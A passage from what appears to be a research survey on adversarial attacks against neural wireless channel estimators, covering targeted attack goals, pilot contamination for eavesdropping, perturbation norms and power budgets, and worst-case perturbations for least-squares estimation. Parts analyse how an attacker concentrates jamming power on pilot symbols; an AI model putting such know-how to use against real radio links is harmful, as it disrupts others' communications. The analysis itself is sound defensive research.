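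The goals differ when the attacker knows h or the noise, as in the white-box tests of Mendonça and colleagues and of Saini and colleagues. If the clean NMSE is −10 dB and the displacement has the same energy as the clean error, an attacker who can align the displacement with that error raises the NMSE to −4 dB, while one who can't raises it to −7 dB on average. Part of the damage in such tests therefore comes from knowledge that no outside attacker has. The goals can also differ if the network makes systematic errors, because an attacker could learn those in advance.

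Displacement also causes a problem for gradient attacks that start at the clean input. It is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Balda and colleagues solve this by starting from a random point nearby.

Published attacks on channel estimation use both the displacement of the estimate and its error against the true channel, sometimes in the same study. Zhai and colleagues design one of their waveforms to maximise the displacement of an LMMSE estimate, then report the error against the true channel. The mismatch is harmless in their case because they fix the waveform in advance, so it can't depend on the current noise.

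Hou and colleagues begin with a weaker goal, that the perturbation should change the estimate. Ordinary noise achieves that. They then maximise the change under a power limit, and measure success as the distance between estimates made while the channel stayed constant. This distance measures how inconsistent the attack makes the receiver, so an attack that produced the same wrong estimate every time would score close to zero.

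### The price of a chosen channel

A targeted attack needs a false channel h_t that the attacker has picked. It has two forms. In the least-distance form, the attacker has a fixed budget and gets as close as it can:

minimise ‖f(y + δ) − h_t‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the least-budget form, the attacker sets a tolerance τ and looks for the smallest perturbation that meets it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to ‖f(y + δ) − h_t‖² ≤ τ

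Solving the least-distance form for every budget also solves the least-budget form, if the least-budget form has a solution. It may not have one, because a network that maps 72 pilots to a grid of 1,008 positions can't produce every possible grid, however strong the perturbation.

The LS estimator gives a reference value for the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) an attack needs. PSR here means the received power of the perturbation divided by that of the legitimate pilot. We assume that the pilots and the channel have unit power on each tone, and we ignore noise. LS passes η straight into the estimate, so the attacker needs exactly η = h_t − h to turn h into h_t. The last column gives the PSR needed if the attacker accepts a remaining distance to the target of 10 percent of the channel's energy.

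| Target h_t | Required η | PSR for an exact hit | PSR within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −h | 0 dB | −3.3 dB |
| An independent channel of equal power | h_t − h | about +3 dB | about +0.8 dB |
| Sign flip, −h | −2h | +6 dB | +4.5 dB |

The middle row follows because the difference between two independent channels of power 1 has an average power of 2. Flipping the sign of a channel requires a signal with twice the channel's amplitude, and therefore four times its power.

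These are the prices at the receiver's antenna. An attacker who ignores the receiver's noise also misses the target by the usual LS error.

The attack in the first row of the table, which forces the estimate to zero, is known as nulling. *Towards An Optimal Reliability-Stability Tradeoff For Secure Coded Uplink Training* (2018) lists it with jamming and spoofing as one of three classical attacks on pilot tones.

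For LS, the error an attack adds has the same energy as η, whatever the direction of η. A non-targeted attacker who only wants a high MSE therefore does no better on average with a carefully designed perturbation than with random noise of equal energy. The LMMSE filter doesn't reduce the energy an attacker needs either, because it shrinks every pattern in the LS estimate. Only an estimator that amplifies some change in its input could let an attacker reach a target with less energy than LS requires.

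### What a neural estimator could make cheaper

A trained network may amplify certain input changes, especially in patterns that were rare in its training data. If a perturbation moved the output four times as far as the input, directly toward −h, the power needed to flip the estimate's sign would fall by 12 dB, from +6 to −6 dB.

Such a discount would probably help a non-targeted attacker much more than a targeted one. Treat the network as roughly linear near the clean input, so that it multiplies each of N independent patterns by its own gain c. A targeted attacker has to move pattern k by a required amount d_k, at a total price of

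|d₁|²/c₁² + |d₂|²/c₂² + … + |d_N|²/c_N²

A very large gain in one pattern removes only one term from this sum. With 72 patterns that each need the same shift and otherwise have a gain of one, the required perturbation energy falls by at most 1/72, or 0.06 dB. A non-targeted attacker, however, can put its whole budget into the one amplified pattern. A network would have to amplify nearly every pattern for small perturbations to reach arbitrary targets, and such an estimator would also amplify noise.

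The perturbation needed for a targeted attack can vary widely between networks, as work on wind power forecasting shows. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, tried to force forecasts into chosen shapes, including a zigzag that no real forecast would follow. They limited the change to any one wind speed to about 0.5 metres per second. Under this limit, a convolutional network that forecast Germany's output from weather maps produced forecasts that closely matched the chosen shapes. The forecasts of a recurrent network for single wind farms barely changed, and in one example they didn't match the target until the limit was 20 times as large.

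The comparison is not quite fair, because the convolutional network takes in 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it forecasts, while the recurrent one takes in about one. With thousands of inputs per output, an attacker can usually find a combination of changes that produces the target output. Channel estimators are closer to the recurrent network, since many of them produce at least as many numbers as they take in. This suggests that targeted attacks on them are difficult, but nobody seems to have measured it.

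Heinrich and colleagues score targeted attacks on forecasts by both how much accuracy the forecast loses and how close it comes to the target. Channel estimation needs both measures too. Suppose an attacker aims for −h but has only enough power to get halfway. The estimate is then zero, which gives an NMSE of 0 dB against the true channel and is equally far from the target. The attack has half failed as measured by closeness to the target, but it leaves the receiver with no usable estimate.

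### When MSE and harm diverge

Both goals measure error as squared distance, which can be a poor guide to the effect on the radio link. Let h be the vector of channels from a base station's antennas to a phone on one tone. The base station uses its estimate ĥ to aim a beam, and the power that reaches the phone is proportional to |hᴴĥ|²/‖ĥ‖², where hᴴĥ measures how well h and ĥ line up. Multiplying ĥ by any nonzero constant leaves this power unchanged.

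An estimate of 2h has an NMSE of 0 dB, as bad as an estimate of zero, but the beam computed from it is perfect. When the receiver decodes data with this estimate, the harm depends on the modulation, because dividing by 2h halves every symbol. QPSK, the four-symbol scheme in the first section's example, still decodes correctly because it carries information only in the angle. In 16-QAM, which places 16 symbols on a square grid, halving moves 12 of them into the wrong cell.

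The estimate jh, which is the true channel h rotated by 90 degrees, has an NMSE of 3 dB. A beam formed from it still delivers full power to the phone, but a receiver that uses it to decode QPSK mistakes every symbol for a neighbouring one, even without noise. An estimate that is orthogonal to h and has the same energy also has an NMSE of 3 dB, but a beam formed from it delivers no power to the phone.

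An attacker who wants bit errors can do better than maximising MSE. To make a QPSK receiver fail on a tone, the attacker only has to rotate the estimate by slightly more than 45 degrees, and the nearest such estimate is about (0.5 + 0.5j)·h. Against LS, this requires a PSR of only −3 dB and produces an NMSE of −3 dB. That is a lower error than the 0 dB of the estimate 2h, which leaves QPSK decisions unchanged. Random noise of the same energy, on a tone with |h| = 1, rotates the estimate past 45 degrees only about 15 percent of the time. Against LS, a designed perturbation therefore causes far more symbol errors than random noise of the same energy, although it does not increase the MSE.

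Heinrich and colleagues call an attack of this kind semi-targeted because the attacker requires the output to stay within chosen limits but doesn't care where it falls within them. They point out that a non-targeted attack without such limits may produce an output so unrealistic that it is easy to detect. In channel estimation, one natural limit is the estimate's energy. An estimate with the same energy as the true channel has an NMSE of at most 6 dB, which a sign flip reaches, so a higher NMSE means the estimate has more energy than the true channel. A receiver that tracks average signal strength might detect the excess.

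The divergence also appears in simulations by Zhai and colleagues, who trained two versions of a feedback network to withstand attacked pilots. Under attack, the version with the higher NMSE (1.31 dB, against −0.72 dB) kept the beam's direction better and supported a 21 percent higher data rate. A study that reports only MSE could therefore rank two attacks, or two defences, in the wrong order. Studies should at least add a measure of direction for beamforming, or of symbol errors for decoding.

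### Pilot contamination as a targeted attack

To make the estimate match an arbitrary target, an attacker must know the legitimate channel h and its own channel g to the receiver. Pilot contamination, in which the attacker sends the pilot scaled by α, requires knowledge of neither. It changes the least-squares (LS) estimate to h + α·g, so the attacker's channel determines the direction of the error.

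Zhou, Maham and Hjørungnes (2012), in *Pilot Contamination for Active Eavesdropping*, showed why an attacker would want this target. In their model, a base station estimates the channel to a user from the user's pilots, while an eavesdropper sends the same pilots at the same time. The LMMSE estimate of the user's channel is then also an estimate of the eavesdropper's channel, up to a constant factor, so the base station's beam points partly at the eavesdropper.

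Suppose a base station has 32 antennas, the two channels are independent and equally strong, and α = 1. Without noise, the estimate has an NMSE of 0 dB, the same as an estimate of 2h. But the attack roughly halves the power the user receives and increases the power the eavesdropper receives about 16 times, to about the same level as the user's.

Contamination also defeats randomised beamforming, a defence meant to stop an eavesdropper from decoding the signal. The transmitter changes its beam at random for every symbol while keeping the user's gain constant. Zhou and colleagues found that after contamination, part of the eavesdropper's gain is constant too, so it can decode the signal. Kapetanović, Zheng and Rusek (2015), in *Physical Layer Security for Massive MIMO*, add that the attack is difficult to detect.

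However, a receiver can weaken the attack by using channel statistics. Zhou and colleagues assume that the gains at different antennas are independent for both the user and the eavesdropper, so the LMMSE filter has no spatial pattern to separate the two channels. Zhai and colleagues give their filter the detailed statistics of the legitimate channel. With a contaminating signal at −4 dB PSR and equal average gains, an unfiltered estimate would have an NMSE of about −4 dB. The attack raised the NMSE of their filtered estimate only from −22.75 to −21.52 dB, so the filter removed more than 99 percent of the contamination's energy. This is probably because the attacker's signal came mostly from one direction, where the legitimate channel had little energy.

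A filter that uses only general channel statistics easily passes a sum of two channels, but one fitted to the legitimate user's surroundings does not. A neural estimator trained on data from a single site might gain similar protection against an attacker elsewhere, but lose it if the attacker is near the user.

### What published attacks call "targeted"

Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*, introduce their central formula as the objective of a targeted attack that makes the network produce a desired output. They then describe the attacker as using the lowest possible budget, and as trying to increase the MSE between the estimate and the real channel. These are three different goals, and the formula matches only the last:

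σ* = arg max ℓ(ω, x + σ, y) subject to ‖σ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here σ is the perturbation, ω the network's weights, x the network's input and y the true channel. The attacker maximises the loss ℓ against the true channel under a fixed budget. The attack is non-targeted because its objective includes no attacker-chosen channel. The paper's account of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation without a fixed budget, again mixes targeted and non-targeted goals. It starts with an attacker-chosen target but later has the attacker maximise the difference from the target output.

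Their "attack success ratio" needs the same care. They describe it as the share of test samples that the attacker can make the network mispredict, but they compute

(MSE under attack − clean MSE) / MSE under attack

averaged over the samples. A value of 0.5 means that the error has doubled, and their highest values, about 0.9, mean that it grew roughly tenfold. They do not mean that the attack fooled 90 percent of the samples. The experiments remain useful as tests of non-targeted attacks.

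Other papers use "targeted" in different senses. *Security Matters* (2018) notes that older work on machine learning security used the word for attacks on a particular input, and that it now usually refers to a particular output. In the EEG study, the "target" is a minimum change in the output. Zhai and colleagues call their attacks "estimator-targeted" and "reconstruction-targeted" after the stage whose error each one maximises. Readers can tell from the formula whether an attack is targeted, because in a targeted attack the attacker minimises the distance to a value it has chosen.

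A limited search of preprints found no published attack that drives a neural channel estimator to a chosen false channel, though the search may have missed one. The closest match is pilot contamination, in which the attacker can choose how strongly its own channel enters the estimate but cannot choose the channel itself. Researchers have studied it mainly against classical estimators.

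## Norms and power: how a perturbation budget is set

The attack formulas in the previous section all limit the perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The double bars denote a norm, a single number that measures the perturbation's size. Researchers use several norms, which can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. If an attacker adds 0.1 to the real and imaginary parts of all 3,584 entries in Saini and colleagues' grid, the perturbation has size 0.1 in one common norm and 8.5 in another. A value of ε therefore means little unless the reader also knows the norm, where in the radio link the limit applies, and how much of the signal it covers.

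### Four measures of size

Let δ be the perturbation on N pilot tones, with one complex entry δₖ per tone. The magnitude |δₖ| is the amplitude of the signal the attacker adds to tone k.

- The ℓ0 norm is the number of tones on which δₖ is not zero.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_N|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the energy, √(|δ₁|² + … + |δ_N|²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single magnitude.

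The four-tone perturbation δ = (0.3 + 0.4j, 0, 0.1j, 0) has entries of magnitude 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0, so its ℓ0 norm is 2, its ℓ1 norm is 0.6, its ℓ2 norm is about 0.51 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.5.

A limit on ℓ0, the number of nonzero entries in the perturbation, suits an attacker whose transmitter reaches only part of the band. It doesn't restrict strength, because doubling every entry leaves the count unchanged (for the same reason, ℓ0 is not a norm in the strict sense). A study that uses it also needs a limit on strength.

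A limit on the perturbation's ℓ1 norm caps the peaks of the attacker's waveform, because the tones' amplitudes add directly when all the tones are in phase. If 64 equal tones are in phase, the waveform's peak power is 64 times its average power, or 18 dB higher, and a cheap amplifier would distort the peak.

The squared ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its energy, however the attacker spreads it over the tones. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change on each tone but lets the attacker change every tone by that maximum at once.

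### Visibility and power

Research on adversarial images settled early on the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) based the choice on the precision of digital images. These images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if no single value differs by more than that. In the paper's best-known example, a perturbation with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit, changed a network's classification of a photograph.

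They also showed why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the most harmful direction changes the sum by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1, the sum changes by 1 when there are 100 inputs and by 100 when there are 10,000, although each input moves by only 0.01.

Even for images, ε depended on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 for handwritten digits, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

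A norm only roughly measures how visible a perturbation is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image is almost invisible but has a large norm, while removing a few important edges has a small norm but can change what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states more generally that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and declined to say which norm was best.

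Delaying a radio signal, like rotating a photograph, can produce a large perturbation without destroying the content. If a 64-tone signal arrives one sample late, the phase of tone k rotates by k/64 of a full circle. The difference between the delayed and original signals has twice the original's energy, a PSR of +3 dB. If the pilots and data share the delay, the receiver easily removes it from the data because its channel estimate includes the delay.

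People don't look at received pilots, so a perturbation's literal visibility doesn't matter when setting its budget. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) calls the ℓ2 norm the natural choice for wireless communication because it accounts for the perturbation's power. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) gives the same reason. The attacker's transmitter has to supply this power, which determines how the attack compares with the noise at the receiver.

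An ℓ∞ limit is a poor model of a power-limited attacker. A limit of 0.1 on the magnitude at each tone allows a total energy of 0.64 over 64 tones and 10.24 over 1,024 tones. A transmitter with fixed power would have to use less power per tone over the wider band.

*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) uses both norm and power limits in its attacks on a neural system that sends pictures by radio. When the attacker alters the picture before transmission, the limit is usually an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 on the pixels. When the attacker transmits a disturbance, the limit is on its average power.

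### Rotations, Fourier transforms and rescaling

The receiver collects samples in time, converts them to tones, divides by the pilots, and often splits each complex number into real and imaginary parts for the network. A norm is easier to interpret if these steps don't change it, and the ℓ2 norm comes closest to staying the same.

In image attacks, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas an earlier attack counted each colour value separately, so altering a single pixel could give an ℓ0 size of 3. A complex tone can likewise be counted as one tone or as two real numbers.

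An ℓ∞ bound allows different perturbations depending on whether it applies to complex entries or to their real and imaginary parts separately. *Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) defines the complex ℓ∞ norm as the largest magnitude of any entry, which confines each perturbed entry to a disc around its original value. When a network takes real and imaginary parts as separate inputs, it is natural to bound each part, which confines the entry to a square. For the same bound, the corners of the square are √2 times as far from the original value as the edge of the disc, so a perturbation there has twice the power, or 3 dB more.

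A square bound, which limits the real and imaginary parts separately, also depends on the phase reference. The perturbation 0.1 + 0.1j meets a bound of 0.1 on each part, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives 0.141j, which exceeds the bound even though its power is the same. The channel g rotates a real attacker's signal by an arbitrary angle, so the same transmission could meet a square bound at the receiver or exceed it, depending on the channel's phase at the time.

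The Fourier transform that converts the receiver's time samples to tones has a larger effect. In its unitary form, which Zhai and colleagues use, it preserves energy. It turns a single time sample of size 1 into 64 tones of magnitude 1/8 each, so the ℓ∞ norm falls by a factor of 8 while the ℓ2 norm stays at 1.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.1j, as two real numbers | 2 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.1 |
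| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| One time sample of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, on 64 tones | 64 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

Many software libraries leave out the scaling factor that makes the transform unitary. The spike then becomes 64 tones of magnitude 1, with an energy of 64 instead of 1. A researcher who sets ε in the time domain and applies it to unscaled tones makes an 18 dB error.

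Rescaling can change ℓ2 as well. Dividing by pilots of magnitude √2 makes η 3 dB weaker than δ. Dividing all inputs by one common factor, as Zhai and colleagues do before their feedback network, preserves the ratios between perturbation and signal, but dividing each input by its own standard deviation changes them. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of jamming detection in industrial networks, sets its budgets on channel measurements standardised in the second way. If one measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a bound of 0.5 in standardised units allows changes of 0.5 and 0.05, which differ by a factor of 100 in power.

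A bound on perturbation magnitudes also treats strong and faded tones differently. Eilers and colleagues study attacks that change the phase of each input but not its magnitude. Under a disc bound of ε, such an attack can rotate an entry of magnitude |X| by up to 2·arcsin(ε/(2|X|)), or by any angle if |X| is at most ε/2. With ε = 0.1, it can rotate a tone of magnitude 1 by less than 6 degrees, but it can rotate a tone that has faded to 0.05 by any angle.

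In tests, phase attacks degraded the networks' performance more than ordinary attacks with the same ε. Every phase attack also satisfies the ordinary bound, so the best ordinary attack must be at least as harmful. The ordinary algorithms therefore failed to find the worst perturbation within their budget.

### From a power ratio to ε

Radio engineers usually state an attacker's strength as a power ratio in decibels. Attack algorithms need an ε. To convert one into the other, suppose the budget covers N_c complex grid elements and the legitimate signal has an average power of 1 on each. The signal's energy is then N_c. A PSR given in decibels allows the perturbation a fraction 10^(PSR/10) of that energy, and the energy is the square of the ℓ2 norm, so

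ε² = N_c · 10^(PSR/10)

Saini and colleagues set their budget this way for the 3,584 elements of their grid. At a PSR of −10 dB, ε² is 358.4 and ε is about 18.9. This ε is the size of the whole perturbation, so it is not directly comparable to the photograph's 0.007. Spread evenly, the perturbation adds an amplitude of about 0.32 to each element.

The formula holds only for unit power. Saini and colleagues normalise the power of the transmitted elements and leave noise out of the ratio. When the legitimate channel fades by 10 dB, the same ε is 10 dB stronger relative to the received signal, so a stated PSR of −10 dB becomes 0 dB for that transmission.

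An ℓ∞ bound converts to a maximum PSR. For example, with a bound of 0.1 on the real and imaginary parts of 64 unit-power tones, the attacker can add at most 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 of energy to each tone, or 1.28 in total, against a signal energy of 64. The maximum PSR is therefore 0.02, or −17 dB. With a disc bound, which limits each tone's complex magnitude to 0.1, it would be −20 dB. Neither figure depends on the number of tones, because the maximum perturbation energy and the signal energy both grow in proportion to it.

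The −17 dB PSR is the maximum under the ℓ∞ budget, and an attacker who perturbs only one of the 64 tones stays far below it, at about −35 dB. Converting from an ℓ2 budget to an ℓ∞ budget is riskier because an ℓ2 budget at −17 dB on 64 tones has ε = 1.13, which would let the attacker put an amplitude of 1.13 on a single tone, more than the pilot's own. Two studies with equal PSR can therefore allow very different attacks if one limits the ℓ∞ norm and the other limits the ℓ2 norm.

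### How much of the signal the budget covers

An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate its energy, so the region the budget covers matters as much as its size. Suppose the budget is −10 dB averaged over the 14 symbols of a 5G slot, and only 2 of those symbols carry pilots. Putting all the energy into those 2 symbols gives seven times the power there, a gain of 8.5 dB, which raises the PSR on the pilots to about −1.5 dB. If the pilots also occupy only every other tone, concentrating on those tones adds another 3 dB and makes the perturbation stronger than the pilots. In practice, the perturbations that Saini and colleagues optimised over a whole grid concentrated on the pilot symbols, even though the optimisation was not given the pilot positions.

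For ordinary jamming, *5G NR Jamming, Spoofing, and Sniffing* (2018) defines two jammer-to-signal ratios, one over only the elements under attack and one over an entire 10-millisecond frame. A jammer that matches the power of a signal occupying 1 percent of the frame has a ratio of 0 dB on that signal and −20 dB over the frame. The study ranked the parts of a 5G transmission by how efficiently a jammer could disrupt them, and each part's share of the frame was typically the deciding factor.

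The right perturbation region depends on what limits the attacker. A battery limits energy over a long period, so an attacker limited by its battery can save energy for the pilots, and an average over the slot describes it well. An amplifier limits power at each moment, so an attacker whose amplifier reaches only −10 dB is held to −10 dB during the pilots even if it stays silent during the data. For this attacker, a budget averaged over 14 symbols allows 8.5 dB too much power during the pilots.

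Zhai and colleagues define their region with unusual care, comparing all the energy the attacker sends from all 32 antennas during the pilot symbol with the legitimate energy in the same window. Both totals include the cyclic prefix, a copy of the end of each OFDM symbol sent before the symbol to absorb echoes. In their system the prefix copies the last 32 of 1,024 samples, so it adds only 3 percent to the energy of an evenly spread waveform but would double the energy of one concentrated in those samples.

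### Transmitted power, received power and noise

A PSR at the transmitter compares what two antennas send. A PSR at the receiver compares what arrives, which also depends on the two paths. Fallahreyhani and colleagues give a separate formula for each, and in the notation used here they are related by

received PSR = transmit PSR + 10·log₁₀(|g|²/|h|²)

A fade of 10 dB on the legitimate path alone therefore raises the received PSR by 10 dB.

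Distance has a large effect too. Kim and colleagues' simulations of attacks on modulation classifiers use a model of urban propagation in which received power falls with distance to the power 2.7. All else equal, an attacker ten times closer to the receiver than the legitimate transmitter gains 27 dB. It could match the legitimate signal's strength at the receiver with about 1/500 of the transmit power.

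Multiple antennas widen the gap further. In Zhai and colleagues' main setting, the two links have equal average gain, and most of the power from the attacker's 32 antennas travels along a direct path. If the antennas send unrelated noise, a transmit PSR of −4 dB should give about −4 dB at the phone. If they send signals that arrive in phase along the direct path, the received power rises by nearly 15 dB, and the PSR at the phone is about +11 dB. The same budget allows either a weak disturbance or one that overwhelms the pilots. Zhai and colleagues treat received power as an outcome of the attack and don't adjust for it. This is realistic if the budget represents a limit on the attacker's equipment, but part of the damage comes from aiming, which would also help an ordinary jammer.

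Comparing perturbations at equal received energy is fairer for judging how well they exploit a neural network, while comparing them at equal transmitted energy is fairer for judging what an attacker with a given radio can do. Converting results from one basis to the other requires a model of g, the attacker's channel to the receiver.

The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the perturbation with the receiver's noise. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed PSR and PNR together and gave the relation between them:

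PNR = PSR + SNR (all in dB)

The relation PNR = PSR + SNR, in dB, holds when all three ratios are measured at the same place, normally the receiver. At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation is 15 dB below the noise if the SNR is 5 dB, and 5 dB above it if the SNR is 25 dB. As the SNR rises, a perturbation with a fixed PSR becomes easier to distinguish from noise, while one with a fixed PNR becomes weaker relative to the signal.

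The abbreviation PNR can be misleading. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, use it for "peak noise ratio", which they describe as a ratio of noise to signal power, making it similar to PSR. They also apply the same power limit to each dimension of the signal, which amounts to an ℓ∞ bound.

### Reasons for a limit

A perturbation budget represents whatever would stop a real attacker from using more power. Studies give three main reasons for this limit, and a norm models some of them much better than others.

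The most obvious constraint is the attacker's limited transmit power. An ℓ2 limit on the transmitted signal s represents this well if the set of signals it allows matches what the equipment can send. An ℓ2 limit on δ or η is a poor substitute, because the power needed to deliver a given δ depends on how badly g has faded on each tone. Energy limits also don't account for the amplifier's difficulty with high peaks, which requires a bound on the waveform's largest sample in time.

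Another reason is that strong interference is easier to detect. Kim and colleagues note that detection becomes more likely as the PNR rises, and Le and colleagues limit the power of each dimension because an energy monitor would detect anything higher. Sadeghi and Larsson suggest treating a perturbation as quasi-imperceptible when it is no stronger than the noise (a PNR of 0 dB or less). Even so, in their tests on a network that distinguishes 11 kinds of modulation, perturbations about as strong as the noise caused it to misclassify every signal at all three SNRs they tried.

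A receiver would probably notice a perturbation at 0 dB. Suppose it knows its noise power exactly and can separate the noise from the legitimate signal. The average power of N noise samples varies by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 1.7 percent for 3,584 samples. A perturbation at 0 dB doubles the measured power, a change about 60 times the usual variation. Even at −15 dB, it adds 3 percent, nearly twice the usual variation.

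In real receivers, the noise power is known only approximately. If it is known to within 1 dB, a perturbation up to about 6 dB below the noise can be indistinguishable from an error in the assumed noise power. The channel is also unknown, so part of the perturbation may look like a change in h. The detection threshold therefore depends on the receiver and the length of the observation, so the 0 dB limit is a convention.

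*CITADEL* bases its limit on the channel instead of the noise. Its attacker tries to hide jamming from a detector that monitors channel measurements. The largest budget equals the variability observed in the channel, on the argument that a bigger change would stand out. The same idea would suit attacks on pilots, but a norm represents it only roughly. Natural channel changes follow patterns across tones, so a perturbation of ordinary size can still have a shape that no real channel would produce.

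The remaining reason is that the perturbation should look like noise, which norms barely measure. A perturbation on 64 tones with the same total energy as the noise has the same ℓ2 norm whether it is spread evenly or placed on a single tone. Spread evenly, it has the typical size of the noise on every tone. On a single tone, it has 64 times the noise power, a level that Gaussian noise reaches on a given tone with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. An ℓ∞ limit would exclude the single-tone version, but an attacker could satisfy both limits while sending the same weak pattern every time. If a receiver averages 100 transmissions over unchanging paths, the noise power falls by 20 dB, and a fixed pattern that was 15 dB below the noise ends up 5 dB above it.

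Researchers who want perturbations to resemble noise therefore add that as a separate condition. Bahramali and colleagues train a generator whose perturbations are meant to be indistinguishable from Gaussian noise. As Le and colleagues describe it, a second network learns to tell the generator's output from real Gaussian samples, while the generator learns to produce damaging perturbations that the second network classifies as Gaussian. The generator also takes a random input, so its perturbation changes each time and the receiver has no fixed pattern to average out.

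The condition concerns the shape of the perturbation and doesn't hide the extra power, so it has to be combined with a limit on the PNR. Le and colleagues also use both limits to try to prove that a network withstands every perturbation their model of the attacker can produce. Their software proved 263 of 600 properties, and more of them when the power limit was tighter.

### A budget that shrinks with the SNR

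Mendonça and colleagues define invisibility differently in their attack on channel estimators. They use the LS estimator in place of the human eye, so a good perturbation should ruin the neural estimate while leaving the LS estimate nearly unchanged. In their first simulations, the attacks also clearly damaged the LS estimate, and the researchers suspected that the perturbation was too powerful.

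They then made two changes. One adds a penalty to the attacker's goal, which becomes

maximise L(f(ĥ_LS + η), h) − λ·L(ĥ_LS + η, h)

where L is the MSE against the training label and ĥ_LS is the LS estimate. With λ = 0.2, each unit of added LS error cancels a fifth of a unit of added network error.

The penalty is a weaker substitute for a human observer than it appears. Mendonça and colleagues compute η with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every real and imaginary part up or down by exactly ε, so η has the same energy whichever signs the attacker picks. The penalty can therefore only push the signs toward partly cancelling the LS error already present, and only an attacker with access to the receiver's own noise could do this.

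For any other attacker, the LS error grows on average by the energy of η. At a PNR of −10 dB the error grows by 10 percent, or 0.4 dB, and at 0 dB it doubles. The rule "barely disturb LS" is therefore a limit on the PNR. Reporting the LS error is still useful because it shows how much energy the attack delivered. Any larger increase in the network's error comes from the network's sensitivity.

The other change makes ε depend on the SNR:

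ε = ε₀·(1 − r)^(SNR/5 − 1)

where the SNR is in dB, ε₀ = 0.01 and r = 0.2. At 5 dB the exponent is 0 and ε is 0.01. At 20 dB the exponent is 3, and ε falls to 0.01 × 0.8³ = 0.00512. Mendonça and colleagues justify the decay by saying that an attacker needs less perturbation to raise the error when the SNR is high.

Over those 15 dB, the noise power falls by a factor of about 32, while the power of a perturbation with amplitude ε falls by a factor of only 3.8. That is a drop of 5.8 dB, so the attack becomes 9.2 dB stronger relative to the noise. Keeping the PNR constant would require shrinking ε by 44 percent for every 5 dB of SNR, and keeping the PSR constant would require no change in ε. The rule shrinks ε by 20 percent per 5 dB, so neither ratio stays fixed along their curves.

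Comparing the attacks of Mendonça and colleagues is also difficult because ε has two meanings. In the gradient attack, ε is an amplitude, the size of the step on each real and imaginary part. In the random jamming used as the conventional comparison, ε is the noise variance, which is a power. If the pilots and the average channel gain have size 1, the same ε gives the two attacks very different strengths.

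| SNR | ε | Gradient attack: PSR | Gradient attack: PNR | Random jamming: PSR | Random jamming: PNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dB | 0.01 | −37.0 dB | −32.0 dB | −20.0 dB | −15.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 0.00512 | −42.8 dB | −22.8 dB | −22.9 dB | −2.9 dB |

If the simulations followed the formulas, the random jammer had 17 dB more power than the gradient attack at an SNR of 5 dB and about 20 dB more at 20 dB. Mendonça and colleagues report that random jamming disturbed the LS estimate more than the gradient attack did. The difference in power could explain this without any appeal to the design of η. For a baseline with equal energy, the jammer's variance would be 2ε², which is 0.0002 at an SNR of 5 dB.

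## The most damaging perturbation for a given budget

A budget ε limits the size of a perturbation, and the attacker chooses its shape. For LS and LMMSE, a few lines of algebra give the most damaging shape. These worst cases are the benchmark for neural estimators, because a network is unusually fragile only if it loses more accuracy than a linear filter would under the same attack.

The examples below use 64 tones that all carry pilots of magnitude 1, so δ and η have the same energy. The channel has an average power of 1 per tone and the SNR is 10 dB, so the channel energy is 64 and the noise energy is 6.4. In most of the examples, the attacker's energy ε² is also 6.4, which gives a PSR of −10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB.

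### Least squares has no weak direction

LS makes an error e = w/x even without an attack, and a perturbation changes that error to e + η. The result is largest when η points the same way as e:

max ‖e + η‖² = (‖e‖ + ε)² over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who doesn't know the current noise can't align the perturbation with e, so on average the perturbation does no more damage than random noise, which gives an error energy of ‖e‖² + ε². In the example, knowing the noise raises the error energy from 12.8 to 25.6, an increase of 3 dB.

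This advantage is at most 3 dB at any budget, because (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) uses the same inequality for linear models with a single output. With weights β and existing error e, the worst perturbation produces a squared error of exactly (|e| + ε‖β‖)². On average, this is between one and two times e² + ε²‖β‖², the value an uninformed estimate would give.

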